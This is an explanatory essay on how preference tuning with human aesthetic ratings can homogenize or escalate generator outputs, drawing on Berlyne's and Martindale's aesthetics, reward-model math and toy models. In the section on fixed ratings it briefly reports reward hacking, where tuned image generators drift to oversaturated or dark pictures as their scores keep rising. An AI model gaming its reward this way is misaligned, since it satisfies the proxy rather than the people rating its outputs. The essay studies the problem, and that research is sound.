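# Escalation and homogenization in generators trained on human aesthetic ratings

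## Arousal, habituation and how aesthetic ratings train a generator

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of image, music and text generators. Developers collect records of the outputs people liked, called aesthetic preference data, and train the generator further so that new outputs score higher by the same standard. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage in language models as largely a matter of style. In one of his examples, the question is how to sleep better. An early language model answers with a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a quiet bedroom. Later models typically give a richer answer, with a title, a goal, a numbered list for tonight and a bulleted list for every day, though the question did not ask for lists. A house style is a look or voice that recurs in a generator's outputs without being requested.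 Homogenization is a fall in the variety of outputs, within one prompt or across many.

People tire of what they see repeatedly and start to want it stronger or stranger. Psychologists of art would therefore expect escalation in a generator trained on people's ratings. As raters grow used to its output, the novelty or intensity of that output should increase from one round of rating to the next. Yet the common complaint about tuned generators is that their pictures look alike, their songs sound alike, and their prose has a polish that readers learn to spot. Whether this contradicts the prediction depends on what people tire of and how much of their tiredness shows up in the rating data.

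### Berlyne's curve

The best-known account of arousal and liking comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. His central term, arousal potential, means how strongly a stimulus activates the person perceiving it. Martindale's *Aesthetic Evolution* (1986) lists three kinds of properties that Berlyne identified as its sources. Collative properties, such as novelty, complexity and surprise, depend on comparing the stimulus with something else, like what came before or what the perceiver expected next. Psychophysical properties are raw sensory qualities such as loudness, pitch and hue. Ecological properties are what the stimulus means or signals to the perceiver. A car alarm arouses mostly through loudness, a photograph of one's own child mostly through meaning, and an unexpected key change mostly through surprise.

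Berlyne held that these contributions add up, and that liking follows the total along an inverted-U curve. Stimuli with very little arousal potential bore people, those with a great deal repel them, and people most like those in between. He gave the most weight to the collative properties. Because the contributions add up, the theory makes the testable prediction that the more a work arouses through one source, the less it can draw from the others before liking starts to fall. Martindale gives the example of sacred art, whose subject already carries so much significance for a believer that formal experiment would tip pleasure into discomfort.

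### What repetition does to liking

A stimulus loses arousal potential through habituation, the weakening of a response as the stimulus is repeated. Habituation also carries over to other stimuli, and the more similar they are, the more it carries over, so viewers can tire of a style without seeing the same picture twice. A few hundred pictures in that style may be enough. The response partly recovers after a break.

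Habituation moves a work to the left on Berlyne's curve, toward lower arousal. A piece that began at the peak gradually becomes boring, so an artist who wants to hold the audience has to add arousal. Martindale points out that music can get only so loud and canvases only so large. Meaning is also limited, because once every painter is painting the crucifixion, no more significant subject is left. That leaves novelty and unpredictability as the ways to keep adding arousal, an idea Martindale went on to test on the history of poetry, painting and music.

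Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc named the mere exposure effect, in which people often like a stimulus more after its first repetitions, even without a reward. Hundreds of studies have since found it with drawings, photographs, tunes and nonsense words. One explanation is that people find familiar things easier to take in and experience that ease as pleasure. Another is that people are a little wary of anything new and relax once it has done them no harm. Under either explanation, repetition should make people like a house style more, at least for a while.

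Berlyne's 1970 experiments suggest how both effects can be real. He repeatedly showed people simple and complex stimuli and collected their judgments as the stimuli became familiar. The simple ones lost appeal with repetition, while the complex ones held their appeal better or gained some. The inverted-U accounts for this because a complex pattern can start to the right of the peak, where losing some arousal potential brings it closer to the optimum, while a simple pattern that starts at the peak or to its left only moves further away. Berlyne also described the process in terms of two opposing factors. *Less is more* (Tang, Cunningham and Walther, 2025) restates these as positive habituation, which raises preference, and tedium, which lowers it.

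The largest body of evidence on the shape of the effect is a 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues, who drew 268 curves from 81 articles. Overall, liking rose with the number of exposures and then fell. In algebra, if *n* is the number of exposures, the pattern is

$$\text{liking} = a + bn - cn^2,$$

with *b* and *c* both positive, so that liking peaks at *n* = *b*/2*c* and declines from there. Montoya and colleagues found such curves for visual stimuli but not for auditory ones, which is a reason to be careful about carrying conclusions from pictures over to music. They also concluded that no existing model of mere exposure accounts adequately for the whole set of findings. And this is a different inverted-U from Berlyne's. The horizontal axis here counts exposures, whereas his measures arousal potential, and evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the other.

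### The dispute over the curve

Berlyne's curve has done poorly in laboratory tests. In 1990, Martindale, Moore and Borkum ran seven experiments on three of his predictions: that preference is an inverted-U function of arousal potential, that the sources of arousal potential add up and trade off, and that collative properties matter most. Meaning and typicality predicted preference better than the inverted-U did. In two other experiments on the theory, preference mostly rose or fell steadily with its determinants, and the trade-off was generally absent. Martindale's own account of art history had started from Berlyne's theory.

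Studies of complexity alone also disagree. *Liking versus Complexity* reports that studies have found rising, falling, U-shaped and inverted-U relations between complexity and liking. One suggested explanation is that researchers varied different kinds of complexity. *Examining Complexity across Domains* describes a similar split for both pictures and music. Some studies found an inverted U, but many found a linear relation or none.

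Part of the trouble may lie in the wording of the rating form. *Berlyne Revisited* (Marin, Lampatz and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 77 women without musical training listened to 92 short musical excerpts. All of them rated complexity, arousal and familiarity, and each also rated either beauty, pleasantness or liking. After controlling for familiarity, the researchers found that beauty followed an inverted U as complexity increased, while pleasantness declined (a correlation of −0.26) and liking rose (0.29). For paintings, beauty rose with complexity, pleasantness fell slightly and liking showed no relation. More complex music was reliably more arousing, as Berlyne predicted, but how people responded to that arousal depended on which question they were asked. Anyone who collects ratings to train a generator faces the same important choice of question.

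People's behaviour can also differ from the preferences they report. Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, put 32 people in a marked-out area where stepping on a mat set off a rapid sequence of tones, and told them only to explore. Some sequences repeated one pattern throughout, some switched to a new pattern after every four repetitions, and some were random. People stayed longest with the middle kind, at 6.28 seconds a visit, compared with 6.12 for random and 5.50 for fully repetitive. Twelve budgerigars also preferred the middle kind to the other two, although they preferred silence to any of the sequences. Yet when the human listeners later rated the sequences on a seven-point scale, their liking did not differ between the three kinds. Preference data for generators usually consist of judgements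 like these ratings, so they could show almost no sign of an inverted U that exists in behaviour.

The main alternative to the curve is typicality, the idea that people prefer good examples of a familiar kind. They may do so because such examples are easier to process, and Tang and colleagues found some support for this. They ran 4,914 photographs, which 1,118 people had rated for enjoyment, through VGG19, an image-recognition network, and counted the active units to approximate the energy a visual system would use. Pictures that activated more units got lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.16. Brain scans of four people showed a similar but weaker relationship in most visual areas, where the strongest correlation was about −0.10. These effects are small, and a preference for easy processing cannot fully explain the ratings, because it would predict that people like a blank wall best.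 Tang and colleagues suggest that they do not because it is tedious.

Which account is right matters for a tuned generator. If raters favour outputs that are typical and easy to process, training a generator to please them will narrow its style even if they never get bored. (Researchers have also found a preference for typical prose in ratings of text.) Escalation, on the other hand, depends on people liking a thing less after enough repetition, and can occur even if the inverted-U does not fully hold. The evidence that repetition reduces liking is much stronger than the evidence for a universal best level of complexity.

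### From ratings to a reward model

Raters can express a preference as a score or as a choice. Scores are easy to collect but hard to compare, since one person's four out of five is another's three. To correct for this, Tang and colleagues rescaled each participant's ratings around that participant's own average, then averaged about 50 of the rescaled ratings for each picture. Choices mostly avoid the problem because the rater picks one of two outputs for the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says paired choices remain common partly because they are simple and easily fit statistical models of choice. It also warns against treating them as ground truth, because people make these judgments under instructions, in a cultural setting and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree.

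A pile of choices does not by itself give a number for each output. To get one, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every output has a hidden score *r*. The probability that a rater picks output A over output B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score would not change the chances, and the scores have no natural zero.

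The reward model is the network that estimates these scores. For text, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and its response. They then train it on pairs from the preference data. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen output scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. According to Lambert, developers most commonly make a single pass through the data, because more passes would risk fitting the quirks of particular pairs.

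Developers want a trained reward model because it can score outputs no person has seen, but those are also the outputs on which it is least reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model a proxy trained from comparisons and cautions that the comparisons do not fully determine its scores outside the range they cover. If raters compared only moderately saturated photographs, their choices do not settle how the model should score an extremely saturated one.

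### Tuning the generator and holding it back

Next comes reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a system by trial and score. The generator produces outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Left alone, it would go after any quirk in the reward model that happened to yield high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes out the full objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

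$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an output, π the generator in training and π_ref the model it started from. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, one samples outputs from π, divides each output's probability under π by its probability under π_ref, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref.

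In the best possible solution, the tuned generator produces each output with a probability proportional to its original probability times *e* raised to the power *r*/β. Suppose the starting model produced two pictures equally often, and one scores a single point higher. With β at 1, the tuned generator makes the higher-scoring picture 73% of the time when it makes one of the two, which is also the share of raters who would choose it. With β at 0.2, the figure rises to over 99%, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

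The penalty also does not protect variety as such, because a generator can stay within the starting model's usual outputs without covering all of them. If it stopped producing half of its equally likely outputs and spread its probability evenly over the rest, the divergence would be only log 2, about 0.69. Producing outputs that the starting model almost never produced can increase the divergence far more.

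Image generators go through much the same procedure. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it for diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. The pre-trained diffusion model serves as the reference. In a popular shortcut called direct preference optimization, developers skip the separate reward model and train the generator directly on the pairs, using the same objective, including the penalty.

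### Fixed and refreshed ratings

The reward depends only on the prompt and the output. It leaves out how many similar outputs the rater has already seen, which matters a great deal in Berlyne's account. Ratings reflect how habituated the raters were when they gave them.

Even on that day, some of the boredom does not show up in paired choices. Suppose a rater would give a glossy portrait three points and an odd one two, and so picks the glossy one 73% of the time. After a month of portraits, she likes both a point less, but her choices stay the same because the gap between them has not changed. If instead only the glossy portrait had lost points, and had lost two, she would now pick the odd one 73% of the time. Habituation shows up in the data only when it lowers her liking for one option more than for the other. That may well happen when only one option is in the house style, but probably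 will not when the generator can offer only two versions of the same look.

Fixed ratings are preference data that developers collect once and use unchanged throughout tuning. The reward for a given picture therefore stays the same, even if the public grows tired of the generator's style. Refreshed ratings are preference data that developers collect again on the generator's newer outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the loop of sampling outputs from the current generator, labeling them, training a reward model, tuning the generator against it, and repeating. In each round the raters compare different outputs, and their own standards may also have changed.

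Experiments can easily leave out habituation in the raters. To keep its experiments practical, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model that labels the pairs. Such a model is useful for studying how errors in a smaller reward model accumulate or fade over several rounds, but it gives a picture the same score on the thousandth viewing as on the first. Recruiting new people for every round would create a milder version of the same problem, unless they had been seeing the generator's work elsewhere. Habituation can affect new ratings only if at least some of the raters have repeatedly seen the generator's earlier output.

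## What the theories predict for fixed and refreshed ratings

With fixed ratings, tuning should narrow a generator's range of styles and may also push a well-liked feature too far. Refreshed ratings can add escalation, but only if raters' habituation carries over from one round to the next and shows up in the rating data. Four small models with invented numbers illustrate how each process would work. They are not findings about real generators or audiences.

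### Fixed ratings narrow the mix of styles

Suppose a generator answers a prompt in a plain style half the time, a painterly style 30% of the time and a glossy style 20% of the time. The reward model scores these styles at 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. These gaps are modest. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose glossy over painterly in 62% of comparisons and over plain in 73%.

Under the KL penalty, the best possible tuned generator has reached a balance, where shifting a little probability from one style to another no longer helps. For that to hold, the reward minus β times the logarithm of the tuned share over the starting share must come out the same for every style. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives from this condition the formula that multiplies each starting share by *e* to the power *r*/β, and describes it as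 an exponential tilt of the starting model. For the three styles, once rescaled to add up to one, the formula gives these shares:

| | Plain | Painterly | Glossy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| β = 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

Light tuning makes the mix more even here, because the style raters like most started out as the rarest. Stronger tuning then removes nearly all the variety. At β = 0.1 the generator makes 99 glossy pictures for every painterly one, although raters comparing the two would choose the painterly one 38% of the time.

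In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the formula's limit for image generators. As β approaches zero, all the probability gathers on the single image with the highest reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that for any β above zero, every option the starting model could produce keeps some probability, and describes this as protection against collapse. In the three-style model this protection is tiny, since at β = 0.1 the plain style appears about once in 8,900 outputs. Outputs can therefore become largely homogenized without any style disappearing, and a user who makes ten pictures would get only glossy ones about 90% of the time.

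In practice, the generator's output can also end up narrower than the formula implies. Liu and colleagues note that the training algorithm calculates the penalty on pictures the generator is currently making. Once plain pictures stop appearing in the batches, nothing in the training signal brings them back. A heavier penalty would slow the narrowing but would also keep the generator from learning much from the ratings.

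The discussion so far concerns one prompt. If raters give glossiness the same extra point in portraits, harbours and bowls of soup, the same tilt towards gloss applies to all three and gives them a house style.

### Fixed ratings can push a feature past its best level

Now suppose raters like a colour saturation of 6 out of 10 best, and their liking falls by a quarter of the squared distance from 6. They rated only pictures with saturations of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which scored −4, −2.25, −1 and −0.25. A straight line fitted to those scores rises by 1.25 points for each step of saturation. The line fits the rated pictures fairly well but keeps rising beyond them, so an optimizer with no penalty chooses a saturation of 10, which the raters would like exactly as little as 2.

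The penalty only determines how far the generator's saturation rises. If the starting generator's saturations form a bell curve around 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, tilting them by this reward moves the centre up by 1.25/β and doesn't change the spread. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the centre lands at 4.75 with β = 1, at 6 with β = 0.5 and at 9.75 with β = 0.2. As developers loosen the penalty, the pictures improve until they reach the raters' favourite level and then get worse, while the reward keeps rising. The spread doesn't shrink until the pictures pile up at the maximum, so a generator can exaggerate a feature without homogenizing it.

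The raters in this model don't get bored, so they like a saturation of 6 at the end just as they did at the beginning. The result is therefore exaggeration, in which the generator overshoots a fixed taste, rather than escalation, in which the taste itself changes.

Animals show a similar overshoot, called peak shift. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* describes Hanson's classic 1959 experiment, in which he rewarded pigeons for pecking a key lit at 550 nanometres. Each of four groups also saw an unrewarded light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres. Later these birds pecked most at wavelengths below 550, on the side away from the unrewarded light, and the shift was larger when the two training lights were closer together. Control birds trained only with the rewarded light pecked most at 550.

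In the conventional explanation, an animal's response to a stimulus is its tendency to respond minus its tendency to hold back. Reward creates the first tendency, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades with distance. The unrewarded stimulus creates the second, which fades similarly with distance from that stimulus. Holding back lowers the response at 550 more than at 540, so the peak moves away from the unrewarded stimulus. *Peak shift, prototypicality and aesthetic preference*, a 1999 commentary by Martindale, adds that the peak shifts only when the two stimuli are very similar. A rat rewarded for a 1,000 Hz tone and not for a 950 Hz tone might respond most at about 1,010 Hz. If the unrewarded tone were 500 Hz, there would be no shift.

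Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, proposed peak shift as a force behind sexual selection. As Martindale explains it, female birds that prefer bright males to dull ones should prefer unusually bright males even more, so plumage brightens over the generations. He also applies the argument to painting, but notes that an audience that initially preferred pale colours would push painters toward still paler ones. Peak shift can exaggerate a preference in either direction, whereas habituation always creates pressure for more arousal.

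A straight-line reward overshoots much further than a pigeon does. With the unrewarded light at 560, Hanson's birds responded most between 540 and 550, but their responses dropped sharply by 530, as Livesey and McLaren (2009) note in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*. People can behave more like the straight line. Livesey and McLaren taught participants to sort two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and the other slightly bluer, then tested them on a wider range of colours. Accuracy at first peaked a few steps beyond the training colours, but later in the test it rose all the way to the extremes, apparently because people had worked out a rule they could put into words. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed studies of many species and found that responses usually peak close to familiar stimuli, but often keep rising when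 the dimension is one of intensity. A reward model that keeps raising its score could therefore be roughly right for some features and badly wrong for others.

People may judge each stimulus against a moving average of all those they have met so far, and this may explain human peak shift better than subtraction does. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* tested this with 24 students, who saw a blue square for one of 11 durations. When the tenth duration was correct and the eighth was wrong, subtraction predicted that responses would centre above 10. They centred on 9.09, shifted towards the wrong duration. The moving average predicted a shift in that direction, but to 7.98. Some human peak shift may thus involve a moving standard. The saturation model doesn't need one, because its overshoot comes entirely from extending the line beyond the rated pictures.

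Image generators trained against unchanging reward models overshoot. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator Janus-Pro on HPS, a reward model built from people's choices between images. Its pictures took on striking colours and often became unrealistically saturated. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also got oversaturated pictures with a version of HPS. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures grew unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising. The direction of the drift depended on the reward model, and both drifts occurred without anyone growing tired of earlier images.

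Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a common training method that scores a group of pictures made for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, scores of 0.300 and 0.302 end up as far apart as scores of 0 and 1. Training then strongly favors whatever trivial feature produced the extra 0.002.

### Refreshed ratings climb when raters remember

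Collecting new ratings should correct much of this overshoot. Raters who see pictures at a saturation of 10 will rate them lower, and a reward model flexible enough to fit a curve can then put the peak near 6.

But new ratings alone do not stop the narrowing. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a generator offers several images, a user with fixed tastes picks one, and developers train the next generator on the picks. If each user chooses from a very large number of images, *t* rounds have the same effect as preference tuning with β = 1/*t*. Ten rounds would bring the glossy style in the three-style model to 99%. Offering fewer images slows the process. With four on offer, no image's share can more than quadruple in a round. If developers train only on the picks, the variation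 in reward still eventually vanishes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) ran such a loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The generator made more and more airplanes, the class its simulated users liked best.

To get escalation, the raters have to change. Let novelty run on an arbitrary scale on which the raters start out used to level 0, and suppose they always want 1 unit more than they are used to. If *a* is the level they are used to and *x* is the output they want, then in round *n*

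$$x_n = a_n + 1, \qquad a_{n+1} = a_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_n - a_n).$$

In the model, the generator learns to deliver 1. Seeing this moves the raters' baseline halfway toward it, to 0.5, so they next want 1.5, then 2, then 2.5, and so on without limit.

The escalation stops if raters partly lose their adaptation between rounds. If the level they are used to falls by a fifth in each break, the targets run 1, 1.4, 1.72 and 1.98, and eventually settle at 3. At that point, raters start each round used to 2, an output at 3 moves them to 2.5, and the break returns them to 2. If the level fell by half in each break, the target would settle at 1.5.

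Raters with no prior exposure produce no climb, because they arrive at level 0 and ask for 1 no matter how many rounds came before. A partly renewed panel falls between a fixed panel and an entirely new one. Replacing a random fifth of the raters with newcomers each round has the same effect on the panel's average as a forgetting rate of one fifth, so its target also settles at 3. Martindale relies on this kind of overlap to explain how boredom could pass between generations of an art audience. Nearly everyone in the audience on a given day was also there the day before, and the few newcomers have to catch up.

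The halfway rule resembles one in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022), which describes people who use recommendation systems. In the paper's version of the mere exposure effect, a person's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the system has just shown. With this rule alone, if a generator already makes what a person likes best, seeing more of it doesn't change their taste, and the targets stay flat. Escalation depends on the extra unit, which represents a lasting wish for more than one is used to. The paper cites an experiment in which happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three 15-second viewings, but this is weak evidence about rating rounds months apart.

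The developers' choice of reference model matters too. On a bell curve like the one for saturation, moving the centre by 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations gives a KL divergence of 0.5, 2 or 4.5. If every round uses the original generator as its reference, each further step adds a larger penalty than the last, and the penalty will hold the output below what the raters want. If each round instead uses the previous round's tuned generator, the penalty is measured from that new starting point and barely slows the increase.

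### Boredom that paired choices miss

Even with the same raters in every round, their boredom may never affect the generator, because boredom that lowers the value of two outputs equally doesn't change how often raters choose one over the other. If a rater values two house-style outputs at 2 points and 1 point, and months of seeing the style lower those values to −1 and −2, she still picks the better one 73% of the time.

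The same thing happens when she chooses among more than two. Ferbach and colleagues use a generalized form of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance of picking output *k* out of *K* outputs is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

If every output loses *c* points, the numerator and the denominator both shrink by a factor of *e^c*, so the chance stays the same.

Raters' boredom with the house style would show up in comparisons with an unfamiliar output. Suppose that output is worth 0 points and has lost none to boredom. The better house-style output used to beat it 88% of the time and now beats it only 27% of the time. But a homogenized generator rarely produces an unfamiliar output. When 99% of its pictures are glossy, only about 2% of random pairs contain two different styles, or about 20 pairs in 1,000 comparisons. Even if the house style's win rate fell from 88%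 to 27% in all of those pairs, only about a dozen of the 1,000 choices would change.

Developers could add a "neither" button. If "neither" is worth 0 points, a rater facing two house-style outputs would press it 9% of the time at first and 67% of the time once she was bored. Her remaining choices would still split 73 to 27 between the two outputs.

Numerical scores would also show the drop, unless processing removes it. Rescaling each person's scores around their own average removes a drop that affects everything they rated. Many training methods do much the same to the rewards by subtracting a group's average, which cancels any drop the whole group shares. Boredom can change what the generator makes only if the reward model has ratings of something outside the house style to compare with the house style.

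Wang and colleagues recommend training on paired comparisons between a generator's outputs, partly because comparisons discard the size of the scores, which they regard as unreliable. This reduced the overshoot in their experiments. But when raters tire equally of everything on offer, only the size of the scores changes, so paired comparisons miss the change.

### Observations that would separate the four

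Variety and intensity need to be measured separately. Homogenization raises the chance that two outputs for the same prompt share a style, whether or not their average saturation or novelty changes. Exaggeration shifts those averages, and it continues when developers keep tuning on old ratings. Its clearest sign is that the reward keeps rising while people's new judgments of the pictures become less favorable.

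Escalation needs new rounds of rating and should depend on who the raters are. A direct test would be to show early and recent outputs to both experienced raters and newcomers. If the generator has escalated, experienced raters should prefer the recent outputs and newcomers the early ones. After a long break, the experienced raters' taste should move back toward that of the newcomers. If the generator has only exaggerated, both groups should find the recent outputs overdone, and a break should make no difference.

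To detect hidden boredom, researchers would have to include unfamiliar outputs from other generators or from people in the comparisons. If raters are bored, the house style should win less often against these outputs each round, while choices within the house style stay the same. Without that check, a lack of escalation is weak evidence against habituation, since new raters or a narrow range of outputs would produce the same result.

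## Poetry, painting and simulated artists under pressure for novelty

Readers of poetry resemble a panel of raters who remember earlier rounds, so their tastes could drive escalation. Colin Martindale argued for more than 30 years that such audiences have pushed the arts towards greater novelty for centuries. His evidence is mostly the works themselves, with very little about how people at the time responded, so it can establish a trend more easily than its cause.

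### Why novelty should keep rising

In Martindale's account, habituation forces each generation of artists to raise the arousal potential of their work just to be liked as much as the previous generation, and most of the increase has to come from novelty.

Artists also care about things other than novelty, and humanists complained that the theory reduced art to the pursuit of it. In *Response*, Martindale (2007) answered that the other pressures cancel out over time, while the pressure for novelty always points the same way because a later poet can't repeat what an earlier one has said. The arithmetic supports him if the period is long enough. The sum of *n* pushes of size 1 in random directions is typically about √*n*, while *n* steady pushes of size 0.1 add up to 0.1*n*. After 25 steps, the random pushes total about 5 and the steady ones 2.5. The totals are about equal at 100 steps, and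 after 400 the random pushes total about 20 and the steady ones 40. A weak but constant motive can therefore determine where an art form goes in the long run, even if few artists think much about it, but over two dozen steps chance alone can move the art form just as far.

The theory also predicts how content will change. Martindale took from the psychoanalyst Ernst Kris the idea that an original work begins in a dreamlike, free-associating state, which psychoanalysts call primary process thought. Remote ideas are more likely to combine in this state. The artist then reworks the material more logically to fit the rules of the current style. To outdo a predecessor, a poet can go deeper into the dreamlike state or rework the material less. Martindale thought poets usually go deeper, because careless reworking soon produces nonsense.

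Within a style, then, images should grow stranger and more dreamlike. Eventually it becomes easier to change the rules than to find stranger images. Wordsworth wrote about a leech gatherer, and because the subject was new to poetry, he could say quite ordinary things about it. French poets around 1900 dropped the rule that the word "like" must join things that are alike, so Paul Éluard could write that the earth is blue like an orange, and getting from "blue" to "orange" takes no deep reverie. Dreamlike content should therefore drop when a new style begins and then rise again, while novelty keeps increasing.

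Martindale considered several reasons why a style might end. Continuing in it may become harder than starting a new one, in which case novelty and dreamlike content should both rise until the style ends. Poets may run out of usable ideas, in which case dreamlike content should level off. Or they may fall into what he called an evolutionary trap, where very deep reverie makes images simpler and more alike, so dreamlike content keeps rising while novelty stalls. His study of seventeenth-century English metaphysical poetry supported this last explanation.

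### British poets and a yearbook

Martindale's study of British poetry covered 109 poets born between 1490 and 1949. He divided those years into 23 periods of 20 years each. From each period he chose the poets with the most pages in the relevant Oxford anthology, taking two from each of the first two periods and five from each of the others. He then picked 50 pages at random from each poet's works and entered the first eight lines of each page into a computer, which gave him about 3,000 words per poet.

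Martindale measured novelty with a Composite Variability Index, which combines seven features of a text. Four are how striking the words are, how many associations they call up, how long they are and what share of them occur only once. The other three are variation in word frequency, word length and phrase length. He statistically removed the effect of sample size from the measures, put them on a common scale and added them.

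The index rose in a straight line throughout, with no sign of speeding up among modern poets. His F statistics, which compare variation between periods with variation within them, imply that the line accounts for about 62% of the differences among the poets and 88% of the differences among the periods. Even the neoclassical poets, who called for order and simplicity, fit the pattern. Their words became less striking and their phrases more even in length, but they used longer words and more words that occur only once.

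To check whether English as a whole was changing in the same way, Martindale applied the index to the *Annual Register*, a British yearbook of world events. He took ten samples from every twentieth volume between 1770 and 1970 and found no trend. This makes a general change in the language an unlikely explanation for the change among the later poets. The test doesn't cover the earlier poets, since the yearbook starts more than 250 years after the first of them was born. A yearbook that keeps to its own format may also change less than ordinary prose.

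For dreamlike content, Martindale used a dictionary of 3,647 words in 43 categories. He had some reason to trust it, because it had picked up more such content in texts a man wrote under psilocybin than in texts from before and after, and more in stories told by younger children than by older ones. In the poems, dreamlike content rose over the centuries in waves about 80 years long. It tended to dip as the Tudor, Jacobean, Neoclassical, Romantic, Post-Romantic and Modernist styles came in. With the long-term rise removed, his best formula for a period's average was

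$$PP_t = -0.48\,PP_{t-2},$$

where *PP* is the dreamlike content and *t* counts the 20-year periods. A period one point above the trend thus predicts one about half a point below it 40 years later. The formula accounts for 27% of the variation in the averages, a much looser fit than the straight line achieved for novelty.

Martindale later extended the study to 170 poets born from 1290 onwards. *The laws governing the history of poetry* reports support for all his predictions, and in 2007 he estimated that the theory explained about half the variation in word usage. He also compared the poems with hundreds of statistical series from outside literature and found fewer significant correlations than chance should produce. He concluded from this that high art has essentially nothing to do with society, although he thought popular art did.

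### Italian paintings and musical themes

Paintings have no words to count, so Martindale asked people to rate them. He chose 80 Italian paintings, one by each of the four most eminent painters born in every 20-year period from 1330 to 1729. All showed a person, but none were portraits. Fifty-one people without artistic training rated slides of the paintings on 24 seven-point scales. He ran a factor analysis, which groups scales that rise and fall together, and took the group containing active, tense, disordered and complex as a measure of arousal potential.

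Arousal potential also rose in the Italian paintings, but much less consistently. A straight-line fit to the painters' birth dates accounts for only about 6% of the differences in how tense or complex the paintings look, while the same calculation gives 62% for the poets.

Martindale and Uemura's music study used 252 themes by composers born between 1490 and 1909. It covered the three most eminent composers of each 20-year period in Britain, France, Germany and Italy. A violinist recorded the themes, and three groups of listeners each rated a third of them on 13 scales. The researchers added a measure of melodic originality, based on how rare each step from one note to the next was in the whole collection. Arousal potential rose steadily in British and German music and almost steadily in French music. In Italian music it rose and then fell.

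The use of modern raters is only a partial limitation of both studies, because modern raters can apply one standard to the whole series. If artists only make up for habituation, a single standard is needed to see the rise, since each generation should find its own art about as arousing as its grandparents found theirs. But modern ratings can't show whether Florentines in 1500 were bored with the painting of 1450.

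Martindale blamed the Italian decline on opera. Many of the later composers wrote for a large popular audience, so they had less freedom to write for one another. According to a Publishers Weekly review of his 1990 book, *The Clockwork Muse*, he believed that poets have mostly written for other poets and that painters paint for each other. Fellow artists see far more art than the public does, so they should tire of it sooner. The explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result. If it is right, it matters for preference tuning, because people who rate a generator's pictures for an hour are more like an opera audience than a circle of poets.

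### Similes on demand

Martindale also tried to reproduce literary change in a laboratory. In an experiment published in 1973, he asked students to complete phrases such as "a table is like" and "a pencil is like", making each simile more original than the last. *The Muse and the Clockwork in the Clockwork Muse*, a set of slides by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, lists some of the answers. Students compared a table to "a horizontal wall", "a dead tree" and "vanquished forest", and a pencil to "a yellow cigarette", the neck of an hourglass and an ice scraper for unfreezing one's view of the world.

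Martindale counted the results as evidence for his theory. They bear on the part about artists, since the experiment asked people for novelty and recorded how they responded. The demand for novelty came from the instructions rather than from bored readers, and instructions to make each simile clearer than the last would presumably have produced a different trend.

### Other causes of a rising trend

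The poetry studies have a similar gap because their index measures only the words in the poems. A rise would look the same whether readers were bored, poets were competing for prestige or vocabulary was growing. The choice of poets could also contribute, since anthologists may give more pages to poets who broke with their predecessors, and a sample of such poets could show a steeper rise than poetry in general.

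Some of the music result holds even without raters. *Statistical Evolutionary Laws in Music Styles* (2018) counts musical features that were once rare in Western classical music and finds that they became steadily more frequent, while the spread around the average grew in nearly the same proportion. The paper explains this with a model in which new works balance differing from past works in content with conforming to their style. Either bored listeners or composers who want to sound different from their teachers could produce that balance.

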